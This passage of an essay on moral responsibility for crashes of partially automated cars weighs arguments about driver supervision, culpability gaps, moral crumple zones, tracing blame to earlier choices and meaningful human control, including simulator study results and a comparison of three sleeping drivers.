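Opinions may also have changed since these studies. Awad's first two experiments date from 2017, when few people had driven a partially automated car. People with more experience of these cars might be more sympathetic to drivers who stop paying attention, or less sympathetic if they have stayed attentive themselves. Even if everyone agreed on who was to blame, that would not show the blame was fair.

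### Does supervision ask too much of people?

The BBC Science Focus article *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* argues that supervising a car that does most of the driving is too much to ask. Its writer describes the Uber crash to her students and hints at the limits of human attention, and about half still blame the driver instead of the company. But she doesn't tell them that the driver had been looking at her phone, which is the best reason to blame her.

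The argument has two premises:

- People deserve blame for a failure only if they could have avoided it.
- People can't keep watching a car for long when it hardly ever makes a mistake.

It follows that a supervising driver who misses a hazard for this reason doesn't deserve blame for missing it.

Beckers and colleagues defend a milder version, in which drivers should bear less responsibility as their ability to control the car falls. They call a mismatch between responsibility and control a "culpability gap". The term comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021). The other three gaps concern people's ability to explain what a system did, answer for it publicly and prevent harm in advance.

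The size of a culpability gap can't be calculated by subtracting a driver's ability rating from their responsibility rating, because the two ratings measure different things. If participants rate ability at 40 and responsibility at 80, the difference of 40 has no clear meaning. But the ratings can show whether blame falls when ability does, and in Beckers' experiment it didn't.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving complex automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. This can happen by accident or by design.

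The idea is a good reason to keep investigating after finding a careless driver, but it doesn't prove that any particular driver is innocent. A driver who had almost no control in the last six seconds before a crash may have had plenty an hour earlier, when they decided to drive after a sleepless night.

Mackworth's volunteers got worse at keeping watch but could still do it, so it is also too strong to say that people can't. It is easier to defend the claim that almost every driver will eventually miss something, even if the driver could perhaps have avoided any one of the misses. If a driver catches 95% of a car's dangerous errors, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of catching 50 in a row is only about 8%.

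A carmaker with more than a million customers can predict that some of them will miss an error by the car, though not who or when. This is a good reason to hold the carmaker responsible for designing a car that copes with these lapses, but a much weaker reason to excuse a driver who was watching a film.

### Blame for an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because we trace responsibility for the failure back to an earlier choice. The legal rule for sleeping drivers works much the same way. Tracing justifies blame only if the driver was in control at the earlier time, chose badly and could have foreseen the danger.

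Tracing weakens the argument that supervision is too demanding. Drivers who set out exhausted, or decide to take a nap, can't use their later inability to respond as an excuse. Tracing also suggests that Beckers' participants were right not to excuse the driver who chose to read the news, since that choice made Robyn unable to respond. They had less reason to blame the daydreaming driver, because people don't usually decide to let their minds wander. The culpability gap is therefore most convincing in the daydreaming case.

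Another reply is that drivers accept the duty to supervise when they switch the system on, which gives them a reason to get enough sleep and plan breaks. But few people know how hard supervising will be when they agree to it, and the carmaker, which wrote the terms, should know much more. Agreeing to a task also doesn't make someone able to do it. And an agreement between the driver and the carmaker can't settle what each owes a pedestrian who wasn't part of it.

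Drivers can also stop when they become tired. This is a strong reply if their eyelids were heavy, they had already nodded off or the car had warned them, but a weak one if they had no warning or didn't notice a microsleep.

Some people defend blame as a deterrent. The prospect of blame may persuade drivers to rest before a journey or pull over, but it can't wake someone who is already asleep. Deterring others also doesn't make a punishment fair, since punishing a blameless driver would be unfair even if it frightened other drivers into being more careful.

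Tracing blame back to an earlier choice doesn't work for a rested driver who had no warning signs. The driver's only earlier choice was to switch on the automation, which the carmaker sold for that purpose. If that were enough to justify blame, everyone who used the system would be at fault before anything had gone wrong. The driver knew that the car might make a mistake, but that doesn't mean they knew they might fall asleep.

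Because tracing blames drivers for their choice to nap, it also has the uncomfortable consequence that a driver who naps and gets home safely seems to deserve as much blame as one who naps and kills someone. In practice, the first driver may never be criticized, while the second goes to prison.

### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design the car so that the person responsible can really control it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control". The system must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and responsibility for what it does must be traceable to at least one human. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper on how people assign blame, adds that this human must understand what the system can and cannot do and its likely effects.

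A Level 2 car that steers towards a stopped van fails the condition about reasons, since everyone involved wants it to avoid the van. Naming the driver as responsible in the manual isn't enough to meet the condition about responsibility. A driver who doesn't know that supervising can dull their attention doesn't fully understand the system's effects. The carmaker's engineers may understand those effects, in which case responsibility could be traced to the engineers as well.

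George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure whether drivers have this kind of control. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 at Delft University of Technology. In a simulator with a virtual reality headset, the participants repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. The car kept its speed at 50 km/h and helped with the steering. In each automated drive, it failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards them without alerting the driver, who had to correct it to prevent a crash.

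The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the car applied force to the wheel together. In traded control, the car steered until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel to take full control. With shared control, drivers reacted faster and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist.

Drivers' sense of control didn't reliably reflect how well they performed. Those who took longer to react to the failure tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. Of the 15 links they had predicted between drivers' behaviour and feelings, the results supported only one: the more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers who intervened more often didn't feel significantly more responsible.

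In written answers, some drivers said they felt more responsible in dangerous situations or when they didn't trust the car, and less responsible on a monotonous straight road or in light traffic. This is worrying because supervising drivers are also most likely to lose attention on such roads and in light traffic.

George and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Each drive lasted less than two minutes, and they had warned participants that the automation could fail, so nobody had much chance to become bored or sleepy. The experiment supports designing cars that keep the driver involved in steering, but it can't show whether shared control would keep anyone awake for an hour.

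Better design might not change whom the public blames, either. *In the loop, out of sync* reports an experiment in which 520 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient died. Participants blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more when the system failed to meet the conditions for meaningful human control, but they didn't blame the nurse who operated it any less.

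### Three sleeping drivers

Suppose three drivers are each supervising an identical Level 2 car on a motorway. All three fall asleep, and each car hits a stopped van that it failed to detect. None of the drivers could have braked while asleep, so any difference in blame has to come from what they did before they fell asleep.

| Driver | Choice before falling asleep | Could they foresee the danger? | How much blame do they deserve? |
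|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate napper | Closed their eyes on purpose | Yes | A lot |
| Tired driver | Carried on after four hours' sleep, with heavy eyelids | Yes, though they may have underestimated it | A lot, but usually less than the napper |
| Rested driver | Used the system as intended | No, if there were no warning signs | Little or none |

A driver who naps on purpose can't complain that supervising is too hard, because they stopped trying to do it. Their best excuse is that they believed the car could manage alone. The carmaker's advertising might make that belief more understandable, but it would be hard to defend if the driver had read repeated instructions to watch the road. The carmaker may deserve blame too if it could easily have detected closed eyes and did nothing. That wouldn't reduce the driver's blame, since two parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm.

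The tired driver usually deserves less blame than the napper because they were trying to stay awake. But they should have stopped when they noticed how tired they were. They would deserve less blame if they had been heading for the next exit when they fell asleep, or if the car had responded to their drowsiness by suggesting that they switch on the automation. They would deserve more if they had used the automation to avoid stopping.

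Rested drivers have the best case against being blamed, but it can be hard to tell them from tired drivers, who have an obvious reason to deny feeling sleepy. Recordings of the driver's eyelids could help, as could evidence of how much the driver had slept.

None of the experiments above compared these three drivers. Beckers' participants blamed drivers whose minds wandered about as much as drivers who were deliberately distracted, which suggests that many people would blame the rested driver heavily too. That blame would be unfair, because this driver made no bad choice and had no reason to expect the danger.

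Some philosophers argue that ordinary ideas of recklessness and negligence already cover most cases in which nobody seems responsible for what a machine has done. These ideas fit the first two drivers well, since the napper was reckless and the tired driver was at least negligent. The rested driver's case depends on whether the carmaker was negligent. If a practical safeguard would have detected the driver's closed eyes and slowed the car in time, the carmaker should take most of the blame for leaving it out. If no practical safeguard would have worked, perhaps nobody deserves blame, although someone should still compensate the people in the van.
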